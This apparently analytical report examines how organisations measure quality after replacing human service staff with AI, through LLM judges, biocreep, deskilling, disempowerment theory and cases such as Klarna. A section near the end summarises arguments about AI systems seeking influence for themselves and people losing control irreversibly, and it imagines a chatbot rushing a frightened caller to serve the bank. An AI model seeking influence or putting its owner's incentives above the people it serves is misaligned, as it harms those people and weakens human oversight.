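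A common objection to keeping some calls with people is the cost. In the trial of the Javo sales agent, a conversation with a person cost $3.34 more than one with AI. At that rate, keeping 10% of 2 million calls with people would cost an extra $668,000 a year, and keeping 1% would cost about $67,000. Because there would be so many AI calls to compare against, the call centre would need only about 3,200 human calls to detect a rise in an outcome's rate from 1.0% to 1.5%. The 1% group would supply them in two months. This works only for outcomes recorded automatically on every call. The group also keeps some staff in practice in case the system fails.

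The objection is stronger for the clinic. If people still handled 10% of its visits, it would need about seven years to detect the same rise. Several clinics could share a retained group, or they could switch to AI one at a time in random order and compare the clinics that have switched with those that haven't yet.

Another objection is that the arrangement is unfair because one group gets a worse service for the sake of a measurement. Often nobody knows in advance which group that will be. In MASAI, screening found fewer cancers in the control group, although cautious observers might have worried more about the women whose examinations had only one human reader. If AI is worse, nearly all the customers get the worse service, and the organisation can detect this by comparing them with the retained group.

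That reply fails once an organisation knows that people do a task much better or much worse than the AI, because it can't then justify assigning customers to the inferior service at random. It should decide in advance what conditions will end the comparison, and rely on audits and delayed outcomes once it ends. It should also tell customers about the arrangement and let them decline. MASAI informed women in its invitation letters and let them opt out when they came for screening. Only 172 of 106,106 did, although some of the others may not have read the letter. Customers who opt out should get the service they chose, and the analyst should leave them out of the comparison.

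### AI models as auditors

A call centre that can't pay people to read 15,400 calls could ask an AI model to read all 2 million. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) suggests that cheap machine evaluation could let a firm that now samples 10% of its transactions check every one. This would make rare faults much easier to find, provided the model recognises them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI models to judge work in health care. The most common judge was GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the 13 studies that reported a comparable rate of agreement with human experts, the rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement depended on the task. Agreement scores were 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documents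 but 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. Agreement among doctors was similarly low on the complex tasks, so the low scores partly reflect questions without a settled answer.

A high rate of agreement can also mean very little. If 98 of 100 calls are fine, an auditor that passes every call agrees with the experts 98% of the time but misses both bad calls. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and would be 0 for this auditor. The median kappa was 0.78 in the ten studies that reported it. In one study, however, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59. In another, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

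The organisation therefore needs to know what share of real faults the auditor finds and how many of its warnings are false. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 clinical notes have a serious omission. At the rates that Fox and colleagues measured for the more cautious of their two fact-checking methods, an AI auditor would flag 246 of those and 2,673 correct notes. Someone reading the flagged notes would find an omission in about one in 12, compared with one in 100 in a random sample, but 754 omissions would remain among the notes that passed. These rates may also not hold for an organisation's own records. None of the thresholds that Fox and colleagues took from their test notes carried over to notes from commercial scribes, so they had to recalibrate.

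An AI auditor may also approve the mistakes that the system it judges tends to make, if both models learned from similar data. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that agreement scores can't distinguish accurate judgment from shared ignorance. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges, and 13 involved no human experts.

Using several models from different companies seems an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 short language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is:

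k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. If the errors were unrelated, φ would be 0 and nine judges would be worth nine independent votes. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18. Adding more such judges could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

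Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so judges may do better on clearer ones. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem with ten judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove the shared errors. When Fox and colleagues repeated part of their test with a Gemini model instead of a GPT model, the Gemini model was also much worse at detecting omissions than false statements.

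Even a perfect judge can assess only what someone recorded. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) makes the general point that a model can't recover a missing fact by generating a plausible answer. A human auditor with the same documents would be missing the same fact, but can phone the customer or patient to ask.

AI auditors are most useful for choosing which cases people should read. Human auditors can review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases without knowing which is which. The organisation can also plant known faults to see whether the AI auditor finds them, and should repeat this test whenever the auditor or the model it audits changes. None of the 49 studies checked whether a judge's standards stayed the same over time.

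### Asking people, and keeping a measure honest

Complaints and interviews can reveal things that the records leave out. Like repeat contacts, complaints come only from customers who know that something is wrong, so they often reveal wrong charges and rude replies but rarely reveal that a question went unasked. A fall in complaints may mean that the chatbot has made it harder to complain. The organisation should compare the number of complaints per 1,000 cases between the AI and the retained human group, and read the complaints themselves. A single complaint about something missing from the register of functions is a reason to reopen the register.

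Many dissatisfied people simply leave. An interviewer can contact a random sample of customers who closed their accounts, patients who stopped booking appointments or pupils who no longer open the program. It is best to start by asking what happened the last time they used the service, because mentioning AI first may prompt a general opinion about technology. If one leaver in ten had the same bad experience, 20 interviews have an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The interviewer should put the same questions to people who stayed. If 40% of both groups felt rushed, that explains little about why people left.

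These conversations can suggest what to measure next, but a new measure that becomes a target may draw effort away from other work, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. To get a reliable warning about fraud, a bank could track its customers' losses but keep that figure out of staff bonuses, the vendor's contract and the data used to tune the chatbot. Someone outside the team that runs the chatbot should check the figure. If it worsens and managers make it a target, the bank will need another measure as a warning.

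People may pay little attention when entering a figure that nobody is rewarded for. The most dependable figures are often those that another organisation collects for its own purposes. The MASAI trial, for example, used a regional cancer registry to identify cancers, so the evidence about the mammogram readings didn't depend only on the people who had done them.

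## How small losses add up

An organisation can test every new system and still end up with a much worse service, because each time it accepts a loss that looks too small to matter. Losses can also grow or become harder to see when staff lose skill, gaps in records affect later decisions, dissatisfied users leave, or people stop expecting the earlier standard of service. Researchers have directly studied the repeated acceptance of small losses and the loss of skill, but the other explanations are theory or conjecture.

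### Repeated acceptance

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot five times, and each time accepts a version 3% worse than the one before. The fifth replacement keeps about 86% of the original quality (0.97⁵). Statisticians who study drug trials call this *biocreep*. A slightly worse treatment passes a non-inferiority test, then becomes the standard for testing the next one.

Three per cent is strict by medical standards. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) explains that trials typically aim to preserve at least half of the existing treatment's effect. If three successive treatments each preserved only half, the last would have an eighth of the original effect.

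A properly run trial makes the worst case unlikely, because a version exactly 3% worse should pass a test with a 3% margin only about one time in 40. But if the trial is just large enough to have an 80% chance of passing a version that is equally good, a version 1.5% worse would pass 29% of the time. Five successive replacements, each 1.5% worse than the last, would leave 93% of the original quality.

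Gladstone and Vach collected the margins from 174 trials and simulated which new treatments would pass, to find out how well real margins protect against worse treatments. They had to assume how many new treatments are truly worse than the old ones. If 69% are, then in the median trial 56% of the treatments that passed would be worse. If half are, the average is 36%. These figures describe the risk that the margins allow, and don't show that medicine has deteriorated.

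Heart implants may be the closest parallel to software updates. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, warns that if manufacturers test each generation of stents or valves only against the previous one, small losses can accumulate, a problem called biocreep. Participants who switch treatments during a trial add to the risk because they make the two groups more alike. If 10% switch, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

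The usual remedy is to keep the original standard in the comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the trials that first compared the older drug with a placebo. An organisation using AI would compare each new version with both the outgoing version and the original human service. It can do this only if it kept a record of that service.

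Comparing each update with the original isn't enough by itself. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, considered two simple rules for approving updates to medical AI. The first compares each update with the original approved version, and the second compares it with the current one. Neither rule limits errors over a long series of tests. If a test wrongly passes a bad version 5% of the time, a supplier that submits 20 bad versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Under the first rule, an update could also lose everything gained since the original and still pass.

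In simulations by Feng and colleagues, biocreep happened regularly under rules without such limits. They designed rules that check each update against earlier approved versions and control the rate of bad approvals across the whole series. These rules reduced biocreep and still approved most of the useful updates that the simpler rules approved. The simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same over time.

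### Loss of skill

Staff are also an unreliable standard if they lose skill while AI does part of their work. The best-known evidence is the colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it.

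| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with it on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

A hospital that looked only at the later period would conclude that AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, without noticing that both rates were below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have exaggerated AI's benefit in this way, because the doctors working without AI had already become used to it. But since detection was lower both with and without AI, the cause may be something less alarming, such as a change in the mix of patients.

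Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which may be partly because their earlier results were unusually good. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate as before (0.063 per colonoscopy, compared with 0.062).

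Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients were assigned to AI entirely at random. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the finding but interpret it differently. They think doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when AI fails. In a published reply, the researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

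Later research hasn't confirmed the loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant. But the uncertainty interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so a loss like the Polish one remains possible.

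The two studies also measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Experienced doctors in Norway had also shown no clear benefit from AI while using it, so they may never have relied on it much.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), a three-year Japanese study, found no decline in adenoma detection during colonoscopies done without AI among 4,712 matched patients. But doctors may have improved with practice over those three years, which could hide a loss.

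Outside medicine, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people lost access to AI partway through a task. In one experiment with 168 participants, those who had used AI for reading comprehension solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for those who never had it. The AI group also skipped more problems. The gap appeared soon after the help stopped, so it may reflect reduced effort rather than a lasting loss of skill.

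Earlier technologies have had mixed effects on people's skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' maths skills. It also cites aviation research showing that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If AI affects other workers in the same way, their judgment may decline before their technical skills do.

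Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that organisations record how their staff perform with and without AI as separate figures, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

### Gaps in records that others rely on

Suppose a clinical note leaves out a patient's weight loss. The next doctor sees no warning sign in the note and orders no scan. If she bases her own note on the earlier one, hers will leave out the weight loss too. If each note lost 5% of the important facts in the one before, and nobody restored any, about 60% would remain after ten notes. This chain is conjecture, and the real loss should be smaller because patients repeat themselves and doctors ask again.

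The gap can also remove the evidence that would reveal it. If nobody orders the scan, no cancer appears in the record to show that the note was incomplete. Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem with a blood test for cancer, where the result affects what patients and doctors do next, so the true outcome may become impossible to measure. If developers train or test the next AI system on such records, the system may appear accurate because it repeats the gap.

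Some errors come back as complaints or repairs. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to show how these errors can slow a service down even when the average task takes less time. Suppose a team receives a task every 15 minutes on average, at random times, and each takes exactly ten minutes by hand. The average wait is ten minutes. With AI, each task needs only three minutes of checking, but 5% come back and need another 100 minutes. The average work per task falls to eight minutes, yet the average wait rises to about 38 minutes because each long repair delays the tasks behind it.

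In the same model, reviewers who face a longer queue sensibly check fewer drafts, since every minute of checking delays other work. Missed errors could then lengthen the queue, which would lead reviewers to miss more. Bartolucci and Vivo's model is theoretical and does not draw on workplace measurements. It also covers only errors that return to the queue, so it leaves out omissions that nobody discovers.

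### When dissatisfied users leave

Imagine a bank's 1,000 customers rate its service 4.5 out of 5 on average. The bank switches to AI. For 800 customers nothing changes, but 200 with complicated problems now rate it 2.0, and the average falls to 4.0. Over the next year those 200 close their accounts, and the average returns to 4.5.

Nobody's service improved and the bank lost a fifth of its customers, but a manager could easily mistake this for a difficult launch followed by a recovery, perhaps thanks to an update. If new customers with simple needs replaced those who left, even the total number of accounts would look healthy.

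When unhappy customers leave, the average rating among those who remain can rise, but how often this happens after a switch to AI is a matter of conjecture. The effect should matter less where people can't easily leave, as in a town with one hospital, because unhappy patients stay and continue to lower the average. The bank can check for it by following the customers it had on the day of the switch and reporting how many left alongside the ratings of those who stayed. If it kept human staff for some customers, it can also compare departures between the two groups.

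### When nobody remembers the earlier service

If a fifth of a call centre's staff leave each year, only about a third of those who knew the old service remain after five years. Their replacements have never heard a colleague ask a confused caller whether someone is standing next to her, so they won't report that the question has disappeared. Customers who joined after the switch to AI won't complain about it either.

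Ecologists use the term *shifting baseline syndrome* for a similar effect, in which each generation treats the depleted state of nature it first knew as normal. It is plausible that the same happens with AI in services, but this remains conjecture. Lower expectations also aren't always a sign of harm. For example, few people miss lift attendants, because modern lifts don't need them.

The loss may start before AI takes over a task. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning a task if they expect AI to do it. A hospital that expects software to read its scans might train fewer radiologists, and then need the software because it has too few.

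An organisation can keep a record of its earlier standard by saving the register of functions, along with recordings of ordinary cases that customers have agreed to share. Later, it can play old and new examples to recent staff and customers without saying which is which. If they prefer the old service, they had adapted to a loss; otherwise, the organisation may have dropped something people no longer need.

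### From one organisation to a whole society

Each loss described so far affected one organisation, whose customers could in principle go elsewhere. *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers what would happen if the same loss affected most of society. Its first part argues that machine learning will make people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a police force can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by making it harder to report. More powerful optimisation helps with both, but the statistics can't show which method the force used. The second part covers a separate danger, AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

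Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on them. Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A state that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI did the work and generated the tax revenue. The economy could then grow while people had less and less influence, and they could eventually lose control irreversibly.

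Put together, the two arguments rest on these premises:

1. Institutions are better at pursuing goals they can measure than goals they can't.
2. AI widens that difference.
3. Competition pushes many institutions to adopt AI at about the same time.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
5. The institutions that would normally correct the damage weaken as well.

The premise about measurable goals has good support, including the case of Stockholm ambulance services that met their contracts while more patients died. It is less certain whether AI widens the gap between what is measured and what matters. In the tests of unstated requirements, models handled formatting far better than needs that arise only in certain situations, but stronger models did better overall. Competitive pressure to adopt AI is plausible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a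 critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has been reasonable so far. Margondai and colleagues cite estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The argument depends most on its last two premises, which are mainly predictions. A simple calculation shows how much correction matters. Suppose a quality worth 100 points loses three points a year, and institutions then restore a quarter of what is missing. The total loss levels off at nine points. If they restore only a twentieth each year, the loss reaches 23 points after ten years and eventually 57. Small losses therefore don't have to end in disaster, but they can if correction becomes weak enough.

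### What could correct the losses

Competition does little to correct silent losses, because customers can't judge what they are missing. If several suppliers rent the same AI model, switching between them may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose to cheaper and faster rivals. That would happen where customers care mostly about price, but oversight could be a selling point where customers can see that it protects them, as airline passengers might.

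Complaints can change whole systems, as they did with Martha's Rule. But Martha's family knew that staff had not acted on their concerns. Customers who don't know that anything is missing won't complain, and as expectations fall, more customers won't notice what is missing.

Law can require a quality that neither the buyer nor the seller would ask for. Legislators can also notice gradual decline. According to Gladstone and Vach, concern in the US Congress about biocreep led the government's audit office to study how the drug regulator used non-inferiority trials. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can use their growing wealth to influence the rules. They also say that AI operates in a "regulatory vacuum" compared with human labour. That claim is too strong, since the European Union's AI Act, for instance, already requires training in AI literacy. Still, courts must be able to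 check whether a law has been followed, and attentiveness is hard to define in a statute.

The most direct answer to Christiano is that better AI can make more things measurable, as CONCERN did with nurses' worry. Someone must still decide what to look for, and a new measure may become a target.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an AI system that does exactly what its owner intends isn't enough to prevent these losses. A bank's chatbot could understand that a caller is frightened and still end the call quickly because the bank wants short calls. A better model would only serve the bank's incentives more effectively, so the incentives need to change. Customers, voters and regulators can change those incentives without solving every technical question about AI, as long as the bank depends on these groups.

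None of this evidence shows that small losses in services are leading to a permanent loss of human influence. Better evidence would come from following organisations after they discover a loss. If most restore the missing quality within a year or two, correction is working. If they want to restore it but can't, because the skilled staff have gone or rivals would undercut them, the argument for gradual disempowerment becomes much stronger.

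## Deciding whether to keep, repair or reverse the replacement

An organisation that finds it has lost a quality can define that quality and retest the AI for it, give the AI a permission or memory it lacked, send some cases to people, bring back the human role, or accept the loss and tell customers. The choice depends mostly on why the quality disappeared and whether anyone can tell in advance which cases need it. If the loss is causing serious harm, people should handle the affected cases while the organisation decides.

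### What speaks for each option

Adding an instruction is the easiest repair, and the organisation can undo it the same day. It suits a system that has an ability but doesn't use it by default. The evaluator should test the instruction on cases that weren't used to write it, because a chatbot told how to handle one kind of refund may improve only on that kind. The evaluator should also retest the functions that already worked, since models follow each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grows.

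Transcripts can show that the AI lacks a permission it needs. If it writes that it understands a customer's shirt arrived torn but that policy forbids a refund, telling it to be more understanding won't help. The shop could let it approve refunds up to $50, log each one and have someone read a sample, which limits what a dishonest customer can take. Giving an AI memory is a similar repair. A tutor that starts each session with a summary of the last one can return to the problem where the pupil got stuck. But a mistake in the summary will carry over into later sessions, so the pupil needs a way to see and correct it.

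Sending cases to people works when somebody can identify the right cases early. A rule such as "transfer every caller who mentions a death" is easy to apply. A caller who merely sounds less cheerful than last month is harder to identify, and the AI that has to do so may be the same one that missed the change in the first place. The timing of the transfer also matters, as Alibaba's late transfers of frustrated customers suggest.

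The case for restoring the role is strongest when the lost quality came from routine contact. A nurse finds the patients who need attention while changing everyone's drips, so a hospital can't send her only those patients. Restoring the role is usually the slowest and most expensive option, but it doesn't have to mean removing the AI.

Accepting the loss is reasonable if it is worth less than the money saved, the people affected know about the loss, and they can go elsewhere. A phone company whose agents used to mention cheaper plans unasked could tell customers that its chatbot answers only the questions they ask, and offer a yearly plan review by phone with a person to anyone who wants one. A hospital can't justify saving money this way if the loss falls on a few patients who have no other hospital and don't know what they have lost.

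### What to settle before the switch

Once the saving is in next year's budget, almost any evidence of a loss can look too weak to act on. A threshold written before the switch makes such evidence harder to dismiss. It should name the measure, the comparison, the size of the gap and the action. For example, if the repeat-contact rate among bereaved customers is more than three percentage points higher with AI than in the group still served by people, those calls go back to people within two weeks.

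People can't set thresholds for losses they haven't imagined. Someone other than the manager who promised the saving therefore needs the authority to pause the system even when no threshold has been crossed.

The organisation also needs people who can take the work back. *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) reports a survey by SHL, a company that sells talent assessments, in which 51% of workers who had been replaced by AI and then asked back wanted a substantial pay rise, and 42% wanted written guarantees of job security. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) reports that only 8% of replaced workers would refuse to return whatever the terms. These are stated wishes, but they suggest that a reversal will cost more than the old wage bill. The research company Gartner (2026) likewise warns that customer service departments that cut staff quickly risk "expensive rollbacks". An employer can lower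 that cost by moving some agents to other departments, agreeing in writing that they may be called back, and giving them regular shifts on the phones to keep up their skills.

No study appears to have tested whether organisations that set a threshold in advance make better decisions, but the reasoning for doing so is the same as for choosing a margin before a trial.

### Klarna: good figures and "lower quality"

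Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI assistant in early 2024 that soon handled two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to OpenAI, which supplied the technology, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11.

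In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Yet a spokesperson told CX Dive that the assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries and that the 25% fall in repeat issues had held.

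The reversal was therefore partial, and at first very small. The pilot had two freelance agents when *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported on it, and the company described itself as "very much still AI-first". Klarna rejects the word "reversal", according to Forkast, and says the assistant does work equivalent to more than 800 roles. In November 2026 a spokesperson told Hong's publication, Fortune, that the company had directly hired a "small number" of highly skilled people and needed human agents for complex and sensitive cases.

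About 15 months passed between the first figures and the admission, and Klarna has not said what changed its mind. Siemiatkowski may have been describing a loss of quality that Klarna's measures missed, since its published figures on satisfaction and repeat inquiries had shown no sign of trouble. But he could also have been referring partly to the thousands of outsourced human agents Klarna still used. Klarna hoped eventually to replace them with the new recruits, and his proposed remedy was to invest in the quality of human support. Ivanova reports that an engineer who tried the assistant in 2024 found that it recited the documentation accurately and quickly passed him to a person. If other customers had the same experience, the quality of the whole service depended heavily on the human agents. Klarna could settle the matter by publishing results for each type of case, with and without AI.

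### Commonwealth Bank: a forecast that failed within weeks

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. It withdrew the cuts in August. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It said it had apologised to the staff, who could keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

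The signal was the number of calls. The bank had said that the bot reduced them by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Staff reported the opposite. The Finance Sector Union told members in a notice, *WIN*, that calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. When the bank wouldn't share its call volumes, the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

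Both sides could have been right about the calls. If the bot answered 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more, the agents had less work than they would have had without the bot but were still busier than before. The bank needed to know how many people it required, which it couldn't work out from the number of calls the bot answered.

The public record shows that the bank made a staffing mistake, which workers noticed immediately and the bank reversed before it had lost the whole team. The record doesn't show how well the bot served callers, although the case is often told as AI failing to match people. It is also not known how much the evidence, the tribunal case and the bad publicity each contributed to the reversal.

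### Ford: faults that appeared years later

Ford had relied increasingly on automated quality systems and wasn't getting the results it wanted. In June 2026 Charles Poon, its head of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had "mistakenly" expected that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Over three years Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers, who trained younger colleagues, reprogrammed the AI tools and ran compulsory reviews to find weak points in a design before it reached the factory.

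Recalls were the expensive signal at Ford, costing $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). In July 2025 the company broke the record for recalls in a single year, even though it had been hiring veteran engineers for about two years. Recall figures are slow to respond because a recall can involve a car designed long before.

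Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's 2025 survey of new cars to first in 2026. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, so it can't show whether the cars will last. Ford remained the most recalled carmaker in America, and its chief operating officer could not say when the number of recalls would fall.

Ford also kept using AI. It has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants checking details such as hose connections, and credits them with part of the improvement. Nobody outside the company can tell how much came from the cameras, the engineers or other changes. It is also unclear how far AI replaced anyone. The experienced engineers left before passing on what they knew, according to The Next Web (2026), and Poon was vague about why they left. Ford may have lost its experts for other reasons and then mistakenly expected software to make up for the loss.

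### What the rehiring surveys can tell

Surveys can make reversals like these look more common than they are. In SHL's survey of 2,036 employed adults, 19.1% of the Americans said that their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them back. Fortune's headline applies the figure to workers replaced by AI, but it is a share of all the Americans surveyed. If their answers were literally true of the whole workforce, about 30 million of the roughly 160 million people employed in the United States would have been replaced and asked back. Hong reports that employers cited AI in only 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and 54,836 in 2025. Even if announcements captured just a tenth of the real number, fewer than two million people would have lost their jobs this way. Many respondents probably understood the question loosely.

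A survey by the staffing firm Robert Half has a similar problem, because two sources report its result for different groups. Hong reports that 32% of hiring managers whose organisations had cut positions because of AI later reinstated the same or similar roles. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* reports that three in ten of all employers cut positions and then restored them. If half of all employers had made such cuts, the share that cut and restored positions would be 16% by the first version and 30% by the second.

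A company may restore a role because demand has grown rather than because AI fell short. Of the American managers who had reinstated positions, 39% gave rising business demand as a reason, about as many as cited relationships with customers or the need for human oversight. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports similar answers from Canadian managers. It also cites a 2025 survey by the software company Orgvue in which 39% of business leaders had cut jobs because of AI. Of those, 55%, or about 21% of all the leaders surveyed, thought it had been the wrong decision.

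In another poll, of 600 human resources professionals who had all made layoffs, 68% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had already refilled at least a quarter of the roles (Tilo, 2026). The gap between 32% and 68% probably arises largely because the pollsters surveyed different groups and worded the question differently. Forecasts add little to this evidence. Gartner (2026) predicts that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire for similar work by 2027, but in its own survey of 321 customer service leaders, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI.

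Employment records are more reliable than recollections. Visier, a workforce analytics company, examined data on 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off workers returned to the same employer. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but had recently risen for reasons Visier couldn't explain. The figure covers layoffs for any reason and leaves out companies that filled an old role with a new person, so it doesn't measure how often replacing workers with AI fails.

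News reports can distort the picture in both directions. An embarrassing reversal makes a better story than a chatbot that works, so the public hears about failures. But *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants a worker back* (Bussewitz, 2026) points out that companies don't always announce their reversals. An organisation that hasn't noticed what it lost doesn't know it has anything to reverse, so it would appear in none of these figures. A better study would list every company that announced AI-related cuts in one quarter and follow all of them for two years, comparing their staffing and service with those of similar companies that made no such cuts.

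### The right to reach a person

Whatever they decide about the replacement, some companies will soon have to give customers a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. California's AB 1609, signed in September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual nationwide revenue. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) also bars these businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as human.

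After a request, the business must make a "good faith effort" either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to arrange an appointment within one business day. It must make the same effort to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and total waiting under an hour. A business meets the good faith requirement if it follows commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve these times. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law gives customers no right to sue.

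The law exempts hospitals' communications about health care, including appointments and billing, as well as some services that have a free version. A company that offers no telephone support when the law takes effect doesn't have to start, as long as customers can promptly reach a person some other way.

An earlier California law, AB 578, has required food delivery companies to provide a human customer service representative since January 2026, CX Dive reports. European Union law gives people narrower rights. Its General Data Protection Regulation generally lets people ask for human intervention when a company relies on a fully automated decision with serious effects, such as refusing a loan. A 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance lets consumers ask to deal with a person before signing a contract if the seller uses tools such as chatbots.

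### Whether a person brings the quality back

These rights help most when the quality lost is judgment. The customer with the torn shirt knows that the chatbot refused her, so she has a reason to ask for a person. That person also needs the discretion to approve a refund, because the company complies with AB 1609 even if the agent only repeats the same policy.

Letting customers ask for a human agent does much less to protect attentiveness. A caller whom a fraudster is coaching won't ask for one, and the fraudster may tell her not to. A customer who doesn't know that she could claim a service fee has no reason to ask. Care is partly protected, since a worried customer may ask for a person, but a pupil who has given up probably won't. For these cases the organisation has to start the transfer itself, using warning signs it chose in advance, or keep human staff in routine contact with customers.

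A time limit can also put pressure on the agents who take the calls. CalChamber (2026), a business group that led a coalition letter about an earlier version of the bill, argued that time limits would rush agents and cause mistakes. The final law limits waiting time, not the length of the conversation, and a company can meet it by hiring enough people. A company that doesn't may shorten calls instead, and then the unmeasured part of the work will get worse, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Regulators could check for this by having testers bring real problems to the agents and recording both whether they got help and how long they waited.

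### A worked decision

Suppose a bank receives 200,000 phone requests a year to send money to a new account. An agent costs $5 a call and a voice bot costs $1, so switching every call to the bot would save $800,000 a year. The bank has recorded in its register of functions that agents listen for someone coaching the caller.

Before the switch, the bank decides to measure successful scams, counting any that customers report within three months. The average victim loses $3,000, which the bank counts as a cost whoever pays it. The bot saves $4 a call, so the saving disappears if the share of calls that end in a successful scam rises by 4 ÷ 3,000, or 0.13 percentage points. The bank will act if the estimated rise is larger than this and the 95% interval excludes zero.

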